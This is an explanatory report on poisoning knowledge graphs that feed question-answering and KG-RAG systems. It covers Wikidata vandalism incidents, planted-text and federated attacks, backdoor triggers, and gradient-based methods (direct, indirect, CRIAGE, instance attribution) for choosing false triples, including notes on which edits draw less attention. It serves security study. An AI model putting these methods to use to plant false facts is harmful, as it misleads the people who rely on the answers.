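# Injecting False Facts into Knowledge Graphs Used for Question Answering

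## What is a knowledge graph, and how do systems answer questions from it?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as triples, each of which links two entities by a named relation. In the triple (Paris, capital of, France), Paris is the head entity, "capital of" is the relation and France is the tail entity. In a diagram of the graph, entities are dots and triples are labelled arrows between them. Many question-answering systems take their answers from such a graph, so someone who can change the graph may be able to change the answers. Poisoning is deliberately adding, changing or deleting facts in a graph so that a system using it answers wrongly.

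*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced one for its search engine. Amazon, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Uber followed. Other graphs are open to the public, including Wikidata and Freebase, which volunteers built, and DBpedia and YAGO, which draw their facts from Wikipedia.

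The format of a knowledge graph allows false triples, which have exactly the same form as true ones, although some graphs also record where each fact came from. *Introduction to Neural Network based Approaches for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2019) defines a graph as a collection of triples "representing facts that are assumed to hold".

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, show what can go wrong with a question about a film: "Which country is Manchester by the Sea filmed in?" The film takes its name from a town on the coast of Massachusetts. A toy graph that can answer the question needs only a few triples:

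- (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, Manchester)
- (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts)
- (Massachusetts, part of, United States)
- (England, part of, United Kingdom)

From the film, the arrows lead to Manchester (the American town), then to Massachusetts, then to the United States, which is the right answer. The sequence of relations (filmed in, located in, part of) is called a relation path. It doesn't include the places themselves, so many different chains of triples can have the same relation path. Each triple followed is one hop, and a multi-hop question requires two or more hops in sequence.

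Suppose an attacker adds one false triple, (Manchester, located in, England). The graph already contained both entities, the relation, and the true link from England to the United Kingdom. The relation path that led to the United States now also leads to the United Kingdom, and a system that follows the new branch gives the wrong country.

Multi-hop questions are common because, according to *KG-Reasoner* (2026), large graphs are sparse and incomplete, and the answer is often several hops from the entity named in the question. Zhao and colleagues report how many hops the questions need in two standard test sets built on Freebase. Of the 1,628 test questions in WebQSP, about 65% need one hop and 35% need two. Of the 3,531 in Complex WebQuestions, about 41% need one hop, 39% two, and 21% three or more.

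### Four ways to get an answer

The most literal method is an exact database query. The query is a pattern of triples with variables in some positions, and it returns every set of values that makes the whole pattern match the graph. For the film, the pattern has three triples: (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, ?place), (?place, located in, ?region) and (?region, part of, ?country). SPARQL, maintained by the web standards body W3C, is a language for writing such queries over graphs in the RDF format. Cypher does the same for property graphs, whose nodes and edges can carry extra attributes. According to W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), still a working draft, a query may have no solution, one or several. The film query has one solution on the toy graph, the United States. After the false triple is added, it has two, and the query does not rank them.

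Few people write such queries by hand. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program or an AI agent often translates the user's question into a structured query. The query returns every matching answer in the graph, but it can miss answers that depend on facts the graph lacks. If the triple that places Massachusetts in the United States is removed, the original query finds nothing. Most large graphs therefore follow what Hogan and colleagues call the open world assumption, under which a missing edge does not mean that the fact is false. This assumption suits incomplete data, but it also means that a new triple does not contradict the graph merely because it was absent before.

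Embedding models deal with the missing facts. An embedding model represents entities and relations as vectors (lists of numbers) and scores how likely a triple is to be true. In link prediction, the input is a triple with a gap, such as (Massachusetts, part of, ?), and the output is a ranking of candidate entities to fill it. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, give the scoring rule of TransE, a well-known model of this kind:

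score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The model adds the relation's vector to the head's vector and measures how far the result is from the tail's vector. If Massachusetts is at (1, 0) and "part of" is the vector (0, 2), their sum is (1, 2). If the United States is also at (1, 2), it scores 0, the best possible score. The United Kingdom, at (4, 2), is 3 away, so it scores −3 and ranks lower. Training on the graph's triples sets these positions, so an added triple can move them. Unlike a database query, the model always produces a ranking, even when the graph doesn't contain the answer.

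Link prediction fills in one missing link at a time, while neural models for logical queries can handle several hops at once, along with conditions joined by "and". In an example from computer security, *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox (a software toolkit common in small networked devices) and launches DDoS attacks (floods of traffic that knock a service offline). The model receives this question in logical form, with BusyBox and DDoS attacks as known entities and the malware and its remedy as unknowns. It then ranks entities as possible remedies.

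*Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) answers such queries with geometry. It represents each entity as a point and each query as a box, which is a rectangle in many dimensions. The entities whose points fall inside the box are the answers. The method handles the malware query as follows.

1. Place a box of zero size at BusyBox and another at DDoS.
2. Shift and enlarge each box by amounts learned for its relation. One box should now enclose the malware that targets BusyBox, the other the malware that launches DDoS attacks.
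3. Compute a smaller box that stands for the overlap: malware that does both.
4. Shift and enlarge that box again, by the amounts for "mitigate by", and rank entities by their distance from the result.

Ren and colleagues avoided exact matching because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the query, and because one missing relation is enough to lose an answer. Researchers therefore test these models on "hard" answers, which *Efficient and Scalable Neural Symbolic Search for Knowledge Graph Complex Query Answering* (2025) defines as those that require predicting at least one missing link.

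There is some doubt about how much neural models add. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with a method that needs no training. This method loosens the query, for example by replacing a named entity with a variable, and counts how many paths reach each candidate answer. No neural model beat the counting method consistently. On a hard benchmark drawn from Freebase, the best neural score on two-hop queries was 5.2%, against 4.0% for counting, where 100% means the right answer always comes first. On a benchmark of questions about future facts, counting beat three of the five neural models on two-hop queries. Scores this low matter when an attack paper reports a drop in accuracy, because the model may have been wrong most of the time before the attack.

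The fourth kind of system puts a large language model at the end of the process. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching outside material and adding it to the model's prompt. KG-RAG fetches triples, paths or subgraphs from an existing knowledge graph. Its input is a question in ordinary language and its output is an answer in ordinary language, with two stages in between, which Zhao and colleagues write as

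G_q = Retriever(q; G), then a = f(q, G_q)

where q is the question, G the whole graph, G_q the small part of it that the retriever selects, f the language model and a the answer. Retrievers differ a good deal. Some pick the triples whose embeddings lie closest to the question's, some apply rules that keep the selected triples connected, and some have a language model write likely relation paths and then look those paths up in the graph. For the film question, a retriever might return the branch through Massachusetts, the branch through England, or both. The language model may also have learned the answer in training. A false triple therefore has to get through retrieval and then prevail in the model's answer.

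### What counts as poisoning

An attacker can insert, alter or delete triples, and each changes the result of the exact film query differently. Inserting (Manchester, located in, England) leaves the true triple in place, so the query returns two countries, the true one and the false one. If the attacker instead changes the existing triple's tail from Massachusetts to England, the query returns only the United Kingdom. If the attacker deletes the triple, the query returns nothing. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless allow their attacker only insertions, because many real graphs require extra permissions to edit or remove existing facts. Studies also set an edit budget, the largest number of facts the attacker may add, change or delete. An attack without this limit would show little, since anyone who can rewrite the whole graph can obtain any answer.

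Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific question to return a specific answer, such as "United Kingdom" for the film question. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. A triggered attack, or backdoor, affects every query that contains a chosen pattern. In Xi and colleagues' example, the pattern is any query about mitigating malware that targets BusyBox, and the target answer is "credential reset", which does not help against some of that malware. An analyst can set off this backdoor with an ordinary question that fits the pattern, whatever other conditions it includes, without typing an unusual code word.

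Sources use these terms differently. Xi and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it causes wrong answers to a chosen set of queries, whatever those wrong answers are. Such an attack is untargeted by the definition just given. The 2023 edition of the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists availability poisoning, which degrades a system generally, alongside targeted and backdoor poisoning.

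An attacker can insert a false fact before or after the graph is built. Some systems extract their graph from a collection of documents, and *KEPo* (2026) describes an attack on these systems, which it calls GraphRAG. The attacker plants fabricated text where the system is likely to index it, written as a dated series of events that ends in the false fact. That fact reaches the graph only if the extraction step picks it up. Someone who edits a finished graph skips extraction and chooses the exact triple to insert. The name GraphRAG does not distinguish the two cases, since many authors also use it for retrieval from a graph that already exists, as Zhao and colleagues point out. From here on, this report covers edits to finished graphs.

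Xi and colleagues' method is a borderline case. They describe polluting the sources from which a graph is built, but their method outputs a list of finished facts to add, so it belongs with methods that edit the graph itself.

### How researchers measure the damage

Systems that output a ranking need measures based on rank. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all questions. If the right answers to three questions rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Hits@k is the share of questions with a right answer in the top k, so in this example Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@3 is 2/3. If an attack pushes the third question's right answer from 4th place to 400th, MRR falls to about 0.50, but Hits@3 stays at 2/3.

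When a question has several right answers, researchers usually report filtered ranks, which ignore other right answers placed higher, so right answers in 1st and 2nd place both count as 1st. Hoyt and colleagues warn against comparing scores across graphs of different sizes. A right answer in 10th place counts as 0.1 in the average whether there were 14 candidates or 40,000, although placing 10th is much harder among 40,000.

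KG-RAG systems often return a set of answers, so evaluating them requires other measures. Suppose a system answers the film question with both the United States and the United Kingdom when only one is correct. Precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 1/2. Recall, the share of right answers that it found, is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Exact match counts a question as correct only when the returned set is identical to the correct one, so this question scores 0. A system that gets three out of four questions exactly right has an exact match of 75%. Hit is a looser measure that counts a question as correct if at least one right answer appears, so the film question scores 1. A false triple that adds a wrong answer can therefore reduce a question's exact match to 0 without changing its Hit score.

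All of these measures count correct answers. Attack success rate is instead the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's target answer. If it does so for six of ten questions, the rate is 60%. Zhao and colleagues find this measure too coarse when a system returns several answers, so they add A-Precision, the average share of returned answers that are the attacker's. In the film question, one of the two countries returned is the attacker's, so that share is 1/2.

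A high MRR or Hits@k can mean that an attack worked or that it failed, depending on which answers the metric is computed against. For backdoors, Xi and colleagues compute both metrics against the attacker's target answer, so a high score means the attack worked. For their other attacks, they use the correct answers, so a high score means the attack failed.

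## Who can put false facts into a knowledge graph, and what must they know?

How an attacker can add the false triple about Manchester depends on the graph. Some graphs let anyone with a web browser edit them. Others import outside data, extract facts from published text, or accept changes only from staff and approved software. The route affects what an attacker can see beforehand and how long a false triple lasts.

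### Open editing

Anyone can edit Wikidata, and the site keeps a public record of every edit. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) used that record to measure vandalism up to November 2014. By then people had made 24 million edits by hand. Privileged users had reversed 103,205 of them (0.43%) with rollback, a tool Wikidata reserves for vandalism and test edits. The researchers reviewed a random 1,000 of these and judged 86% to be vandalism.

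They also reviewed 1,000 edits that nobody had reversed with Wikidata's standard tools, and found that 11 were vandalism. Across almost 24 million such edits, that rate would mean about 260,000 missed cases, compared with about 89,000 cases of actual vandalism among the rollbacks. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even at half that rate, editors would have missed more vandalism than they rolled back.

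Later counts are lower. The *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) reports about 200,000 rollbacks among 82 million manual edits up to June 2016, or 0.24%. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017), an entry in that competition, puts the malicious share at 0.1% to 0.2% of more than 6,000 human edits an hour, or roughly 6 to 12 malicious edits an hour. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) report in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* that Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to check one by one.

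Heindorf and colleagues found that about 57% of this vandalism changed labels, descriptions and other text rather than triples. About 40% changed structured content, which includes triples but also links to Wikipedia articles. The entry for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo had the most cases, 47. But 70% of cases were the only one in their entry's history, so monitoring only the most frequently vandalized entries would miss most cases.

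Trokhymovych and colleagues found that vandalism persists more than twice as long in non-English text as in English. All these figures describe vandals, many of whom make no effort to be believed. They show that an attacker could add false facts by editing, but they provide little evidence of how often volunteers would catch a careful one.

### Copies in assistants and search panels

Reversing an edit does not correct the systems that have already copied it. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that in 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got the pop song "Despacito" after someone vandalised Wikidata's entry for the country.

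In July 2018, Apple's assistant Siri told people that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died on July 2, though he was alive. According to Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018), a teenager got this answer when he asked Siri how old Lee was. The history of Lee's Wikidata entry showed that a user had added a date of death. Gizmodo's unnamed sources traced Siri's answer to that edit, and Apple declined to comment. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 7/4/18* (2018), a post on a science-fiction news site, reports that another editor reversed the change in less than an hour.

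A false edit can be copied even if it stays up for a much shorter time. On May 31, 2018, someone added "Nazism" to the ideologies listed in Wikipedia's article on the California Republican Party. An editor removed it within a minute, but Poynter (2018) reported that Google had apparently already copied the page. Google told Poynter that its systems catch vandalism before it affects search results, but that errors occasionally get through.

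In August 2026, a vandal wrote in Wikipedia that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been assassinated. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that an editor reversed the change after 42 minutes and that several temporary accounts then briefly restored it. Meanwhile, Google's information card on Altman gave August 12 as his date of death (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*). The card took longer to correct than the article, according to tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*.

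InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it builds such cards from hundreds of web sources, with Wikipedia among the most used. Using many sources evidently did not stop one bad edit from reaching the card. The article also reports 22 edits to Altman's page that day, compared with five in the whole previous month, so there was a visible warning sign.

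Apple and Google published facts that someone else maintained, as does any organisation that imports a third-party data feed. A tampered commercial feed could do the same damage, but these cases all began on open wikis, so they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with a commercial feed. People noticed these errors because the facts were so well known. A false triple about a rare drug or a small town would attract less attention, so the famous cases are probably a poor guide to how many errors get through.

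### Published text

An attacker can also plant text for a system to turn into triples, without touching the graph directly. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested one such attack, GRAGPoison, which succeeded on up to 98% of its target questions. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, edited existing text instead of adding more. Their targeted attack, TKPA, succeeded 93.1% of the time and changed as few as 48 words in a text of 94,496. The fabricated histories in *KEPo* go into public sources that web crawlers are likely to visit, such as Wikipedia. All three are laboratory results, but they show that false text can survive conversion into a graph.

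Researchers build graphs from the medical literature to look for new uses of existing drugs. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built such a graph from 3,818,528 papers. They then developed Scorpius, a text generator that writes a fake abstract linking a drug to promote with a target disease. Adding one of these abstracts to the collection lifted the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs.

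The experiment begins with the fake abstract already among the real ones, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to get one past a journal or a preprint server. The fake abstracts had lower perplexity than ChatGPT's, meaning their wording was more predictable to a language model. The researchers took this as a sign that people would struggle to spot them, but perplexity measures fluency, and a fluent abstract can still look wrong to a specialist who knows the drug.

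### Shared training across organisations

Federated training lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train one embedding model without showing each other their graphs. Each organisation trains on its own triples and sends only the resulting vectors to a central server. The server combines them and sends the result back, and the cycle repeats.

A dishonest participant cannot write a triple into another organisation's graph, but can still affect that organisation's model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack in *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*.

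1. The attacker infers which relations the victim's graph contains.
2. The attacker creates false triples with those relations and trains a private model on them.
3. The attacker uses that model to produce misleading updates, which it sends to the server in place of honest ones.
4. The server mixes these updates into the shared vectors, and the victim's model begins to predict the false facts.

With TransE as the embedding model, the attack succeeded every time on one standard dataset and barely changed ordinary accuracy. The victim could inspect every triple in its own graph and find nothing wrong, because the false facts exist only in the attacker's data and in the vectors. The evidence comes from experiments, and the attack applies only where organisations train models together.

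### Staff and software with write access

Community-approved bots made about 85% of the 168 million Wikidata revisions that Heindorf and colleagues examined. The researchers excluded these revisions from their count because they wanted to study ill-intentioned people, so their vandalism rates do not cover edits by hijacked or badly written bots.

Inside a company, the equivalent is an employee or a program with permission to change the database. Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) in effect tested such an attacker in *LoSA*. They justify their attack by pointing out that anyone can edit open graphs, but their method sends deletions directly to the database through its update interface. An employee could do the same, as could an AI agent with a tool for writing to the graph. None of the public incidents above involved an insider, so the case for this route rests on what such access permits.

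### How much an attacker has to know

Published attacks differ widely in how much the attacker is assumed to know. The table is ordered from full access to almost none. "Model" here means whatever produces the answers, whether an embedding model, a query translator or a language model.

| Attack | Graph | Model | Target questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attacks on embedding models | Full access | Full access | Known | Known |
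| Pokharel and colleagues | Full access | Can only send questions | Known | Found by querying the graph |
| Wen and colleagues, targeted attack | No access, but can edit the source text | Knows the general design | Known | Available from the source text |
| *KEPo* | No access | Can only send questions | Known | Taken from the system's replies |
| Liang and colleagues | No access | No access | Known | Inferred from the questions |
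| Wen and colleagues, universal attack | No access, but can edit the source text | Knows only that it builds a graph from text | Unknown | Unknown |

An attacker at the top of the table can calculate which triples matter most. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds and removes the neighbouring triples with the most influence on a chosen fact. It uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Xi and colleagues' attacker falls between the extremes and uses a surrogate graph to plan the attack.

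It is more realistic to assume that an attacker can read the whole graph when the graph is public. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes Wikidata's full revision history for free, so an attacker can study it. An attacker who has the graph can also easily find the right answer to a target question, as Pokharel and colleagues do by translating the question into SPARQL and running the query. An attacker who could see all of a hospital's private graph would probably already be an insider.

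An attack's stated assumptions do not always match its method. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker in their targeted attack has no access to the finished graph, yet the attack begins by measuring how central an entity is within each part of that graph. An attacker without access would have to build a copy from the same text and hope it was similar to the original. That may be feasible when the text is public, but it requires more of the attacker than "no access" suggests.

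Attacks that assume no view of the graph tend to plant text, because an attacker who inserts a triple directly has to see at least part of the graph to write entities and relations in the form it uses. A planted article can be written in ordinary language, which the system then converts into triples.

Some attacks also assume that the attacker knows the questions in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks against systems that retrieve outside material. In 33 of them, the attacker has a fixed target known beforehand. In the other 31, the attacker either aims at unknown future questions or explores a private collection to see what it contains.

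An attacker needs little knowledge to target simple facts, since anyone can guess that people will ask how old a celebrity is. Whoever edited Stan Lee's entry needed to know nothing about Siri's software. Multi-hop questions are harder to anticipate, because the attacker has to guess both what people will ask and which triples the system will follow.

### Do the usual restrictions match Wikidata's rules?

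Researchers restrict their attackers to keep the experiments realistic. Zhao and colleagues allow only insertions because they assume that other edits often need extra permissions. Pokharel and colleagues instead limit their attacker to deleting triples, with no ability to create entities or relations. Both groups present these limits as practical, so the limits are worth checking against a graph that people can actually edit.

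On Wikidata, anyone who can add a fact can generally also change or delete one. In the sample Trokhymovych and colleagues studied, from September 2021 to September 2023, anonymous users made 24% of the edits that changed existing content and 14% of those that removed it. An attacker who can only insert facts can therefore do less than a real visitor to the site.

A better reason to prefer insertions might be that they draw less attention. In the same sample, editors reversed 11% of additions, 29% of changes and 35% of removals. The sample deliberately over-represents reversed edits, so these rates are useful only for comparison. Even then, additions may survive more often simply because more of them are made in good faith. Finding out whether false additions outlast false changes would require comparing the two directly.

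The ban on new entities does not match Wikidata either. According to a bug report about a test version of the site on Wikimedia Phabricator (2024), the public task tracker for Wikimedia software, people should be able to create a new item (Wikidata's word for an entity) without logging in. Library Carpentry's *Introduction to editing* teaches beginners to create items as a basic skill. Still, a new item is of little use to an attacker until something links to it. Liang and colleagues make the related point that, in graphs built from text, retrieval favours entities that already have many connections.

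The ban on new relations is more realistic. The Library Carpentry lesson directs learners to lists of approved properties, Wikidata's word for relations. New properties must be proposed publicly, and only administrators and a small group of appointed users can create them, so an attacker has to use existing ones.

Wikidata also has a restriction that is missing from Pokharel and colleagues' threat model. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator records a consensus to semi-protect every item used by 500 or more Wikimedia pages, and a later Phabricator comment dates the policy's adoption to 2019. Semi-protection blocks edits from anonymous users and very new accounts. On Altman's Wikipedia page, for example, editors needed an account at least four days old with at least ten edits, which a patient attacker could get.

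The 500-page threshold is based on use by Wikimedia's own sites, so an item that matters greatly to an outside medical system could remain open for anyone to edit. Wikidata also stores each triple on the page of its head entity, so protecting an item does not stop people from linking to it. For example, the false triple (Manchester, located in, England) would go on the page for Manchester, so semi-protecting the page for England would not prevent it.

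## How does an added triple change what an embedding model predicts?

A false triple changes an embedding model's predictions only after someone retrains the model on the altered graph, because the model predicts from vectors that were fitted to the whole graph during training. A database query reads the triples directly, so a false one takes effect immediately.

Training begins with random vectors and treats every triple in the graph as a true example. The training program makes false examples by swapping the head or tail for another entity, so (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts) might become (Manchester, located in, Peru). It then adjusts the vectors in small steps so that true examples score higher than false ones. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from that goal, and training reduces the total loss over all the triples.

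Models differ in how they compute the score. TransE uses the distance rule from the first section, −‖h + r − t‖. DistMult, another standard model, multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the results:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

Suppose "located in" is (1, 1), Massachusetts is (2, 1) and England is (1, 2). If Manchester is at (1, 0), Massachusetts scores 2 and England scores 1, and moving Manchester to (0, 1) swaps the scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) call TransE an additive model and DistMult a multiplicative one. Some attacks work much better on one kind than on the other.

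In both kinds, training places an entity's vector at a compromise among all the triples that contain it. A new triple adds a term to the total loss, so retraining produces a different compromise.

### A worked example

Suppose TransE has learned these positions in two dimensions:

- Manchester: (0, 0)
- "located in": (1, 0)
- Massachusetts: (1, 0)
- England: (1, 1)

Manchester plus "located in" gives (1, 0), exactly where Massachusetts is. England is 1 away, so it ranks lower. The attacker now adds (Manchester, home of, Manchester United), which is true of the English city but false of the American town. If "home of" is (0, 1) and Manchester United is at (0, 3), this triple would fit perfectly with Manchester at (0, 2). Retraining therefore pulls Manchester towards that point. With all the other vectors held fixed, the distances change as follows:

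| Manchester's position | Distance to Massachusetts | Distance to England |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

England ranks first once Manchester moves past (0, 0.5), and it fits perfectly when Manchester reaches (0, 1). Although the false triple mentions neither England nor "located in", it changes the answer to a question about both.

How far Manchester moves depends on its other triples. Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss is the squared distance and that n true triples each pull Manchester towards (0, 0). Manchester then settles at the average of the points it is pulled towards, which is (0, 2/(n + 1)). With one true triple, it reaches (0, 1) and England ranks first. With three, it reaches (0, 0.5) and England ties with Massachusetts. With four or more, Massachusetts stays first.

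Real training also moves the other vectors and uses false examples, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But by the same logic, entities with few facts should be easier to move, and the standard test graphs differ greatly in the number of facts per entity. An entity appears in about four training triples on average in WN18RR, which links English words, and in about 38 in FB15k-237, which is drawn from Freebase.

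### Direct and indirect attacks

An attacker can work through the example backwards by deciding where an entity should move, then looking for a triple that would move it there. The attacks in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) work this way. They target true facts that are missing from the training graph but that the model should be able to predict. They move entities because relations are harder to shift, since a typical relation appears in far more triples than a typical entity does. Freebase, for example, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

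A direct attack adds triples about an entity in the target fact itself. For a target (h, r, t), it has four steps.

1. Find the change in h that lowers the target's score f fastest: ε = −s · ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h. The derivative points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, the minus sign reverses it, and s sets the size of the step.
2. List candidate triples by combining the head entity with every relation and every possible tail, or with a random sample of them.
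3. Give each candidate (h, r′, t′) a benefit score: λ₂ f(h + ε, r′, t′) − λ₃ f(h, r′, t′), where λ₂ and λ₃ are adjustable weights. A good candidate fits the new position better than the old one.
4. Add the candidates with the highest benefit, up to the edit budget.

If the shift in the worked example is (0, 1) and both weights are 1, the Manchester United triple scores −2 before the shift and −1 after it, so its benefit is 1. A triple that would fit if Manchester were at (0, −2) goes from −2 to −3, so its benefit is −1 and adding it would pull Manchester in the wrong direction. For deletions, the attacker does the reverse and removes triples that fit the old position well and the new one badly.

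Someone who doubts an answer about Manchester will probably check the facts about Manchester first. An indirect attack avoids those facts and edits triples about another entity, the proxy, that is one or more hops away. Moving the proxy shifts its neighbours, and the effect travels back to the target. To plan this, the attacker works outwards from the target entity and calculates how each neighbour would have to move to pull the previous one in the right direction. The benefit score for the final edit includes a penalty:

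indirect benefit = benefit at the proxy − λ log(average + maximum number of triples per entity on the path)

The penalty reflects the dilution in the worked example: an entity with many other triples hardly moves when one neighbour does.

Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 target facts from each of two graphs, FB15k and WN18, which are earlier versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR. The table gives the results for TransE, with figures for random edits in brackets. Before the attacks, TransE's MRR was 0.26 on FB15k and 0.39 on WN18.

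| Attack | Edits per target (FB15k, WN18) | MRR on FB15k | MRR on WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, adding | 8, 6 | 0.24 (0.24) | 0.21 (0.30) |
| Direct, deleting | 4, 1 | 0.19 (0.26) | 0.11 (0.36) |
| Indirect, adding | 60, 20 | 0.23 (0.25) | 0.32 (0.42) |
| Indirect, deleting | 20, 5 | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.35 (0.44) |

Direct additions worked well on WN18, cutting Hits@10 from 70% to 53%. TransR's score fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and RESCAL's from 0.41 to 0.30. On FB15k, chosen additions lowered TransE's MRR no more than random ones did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to FB15k having more facts per entity.

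The evidence for indirect attacks is weaker. The researchers inserted the edits for all 100 targets at once, so the indirect attack on FB15k added up to 6,000 false triples and lowered MRR only slightly. On WN18, random indirect deletions raised MRR from 0.39 to 0.44. If random deletions can move the score that much, much of a drop to 0.35 could be due to chance. The claim that indirect attacks are hard to detect is also untested. It rests on the number of facts to check growing exponentially with each hop, but nobody in the experiment tried to find the edits.

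### Estimating the damage without retraining

The benefit score ranks candidates, but it doesn't estimate how far the target's score will fall. Measuring the fall exactly would require adding each candidate, retraining the model and comparing the target's scores before and after. That is impractical even for YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities, where a single target has about 4.5 million candidates. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduces CRIAGE, which estimates the effect of an edit from an already trained model.

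CRIAGE considers false triples that share the target's tail, so for a target (h, r, t) it looks for some (h′, r′, t). It assumes that only the tail's vector moves noticeably. In DistMult, the target's score is z · t, where z is the head and relation multiplied position by position. With z′ as the same product for the false triple, the estimate is

change in score ≈ (1 − φ) · z · (H + φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀz′)⁻¹ · z′ᵀ

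Here φ is the probability the model assigns to the false triple before it is added. If φ is close to 1, adding the triple changes little. H, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how firmly the tail's existing triples hold its vector in place.

For a simple example, suppose each vector is a single number, and let z = 1, z′ = −1 and φ = 0.1. If H is 2, the target's score falls by 0.9/2.09, or about 0.43. If H is 20, because many facts constrain the tail's vector, the score falls by only about 0.04.

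Even with a quick estimate, checking 4.5 million candidates for every target would take too long. CRIAGE instead treats z′ as a freely adjustable vector and follows the gradient to the value that does the most damage. A second neural network converts that vector into an actual entity and relation. In tests, this network recovered the correct pair about 90% to 98% of the time. On two tiny graphs, the estimated rankings of candidate additions were also compared with the rankings from actual retraining, and the correlations were 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

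Adding one false triple per target did more damage when the model had ranked the target first by only a narrow margin. Over all the test facts in YAGO3-10, DistMult's Hits@1 fell from 37% to 29.1%, compared with 34.9% for random additions. On the 100 facts that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins, Hits@1 fell from 100% to 58%, compared with 87.6% for random additions.

Another version of the attack raises the closest wrong answer's score instead of lowering the right answer's. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found this easier because a wrong answer has no existing evidence for the attacker to overcome. Choosing the more promising version for each target lowered Hits@1 on the narrow-margin facts to 49.3%, and to 72.7% on WN18. Hits@1 stayed slightly higher on both graphs for ConvE, a neural network model, at 54.8% and 78.4%.

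Many of the chosen triples are absurd. For example, CRIAGE proposed adding (Gmina Krzeszyce, has gender, Amsterdam), which states that a Polish district's gender is a Dutch city, to weaken the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam. The method often chooses triples that make the tail look like a different type of thing, which may change the model's prediction but would be obvious to a person.

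### Finding the triples a prediction depends on

Bhardwaj and colleagues start from the true triples. They use instance attribution methods, which explain a model's prediction by finding the training examples that contributed most to it. They measure the influence of a training triple x on a target T in three ways.

- **Similar vectors.** For DistMult, multiply a triple's three vectors position by position, but don't add up the results. This gives each triple its own vector, v. One measure of influence is the cosine similarity cos(v(T), v(x)).
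- **Similar gradients.** Compute how each triple's loss would change the model's vectors, written g. Influence is high when g(T) and g(x) point the same way.
- **Influence functions.** Estimate the effect of removing x as g(T) · H⁻¹g(x), where H is again a matrix of second derivatives, this time for the whole model.

The deletion attack removes the most influential triple that shares an entity with the target. The addition attack copies that triple and replaces one of its entities with the one whose vector is least similar. Suppose the prediction that Manchester is in Massachusetts depends most on (Manchester, borders, Gloucester), where Gloucester is another town on the Massachusetts coast. The attacker would add a triple in which Manchester borders the entity whose vector is least similar to Gloucester's.

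The researchers allowed one edit per target and tested DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. For each model and graph, they used up to 100 targets that the model had ranked first, so MRR started at 1.00. TransE ranked only 15 test facts first on WN18RR, so its results there are less certain.

They report that their methods improved on the baselines by up to 62%. The deletion results include a gap of that size in percentage points. For DistMult on WN18RR, the chosen deletions cut MRR by 75%, while random deletions near the target cut it by 13%. Additions did far less damage, and their largest lead over random additions was 11 points, when the best addition lowered MRR to 0.86 for ComplEx and 0.88 for ConvE on WN18RR. On FB15k-237 the lead never exceeded 5 points. For TransE on WN18RR, random additions near the target did slightly more damage than any of the chosen ones.

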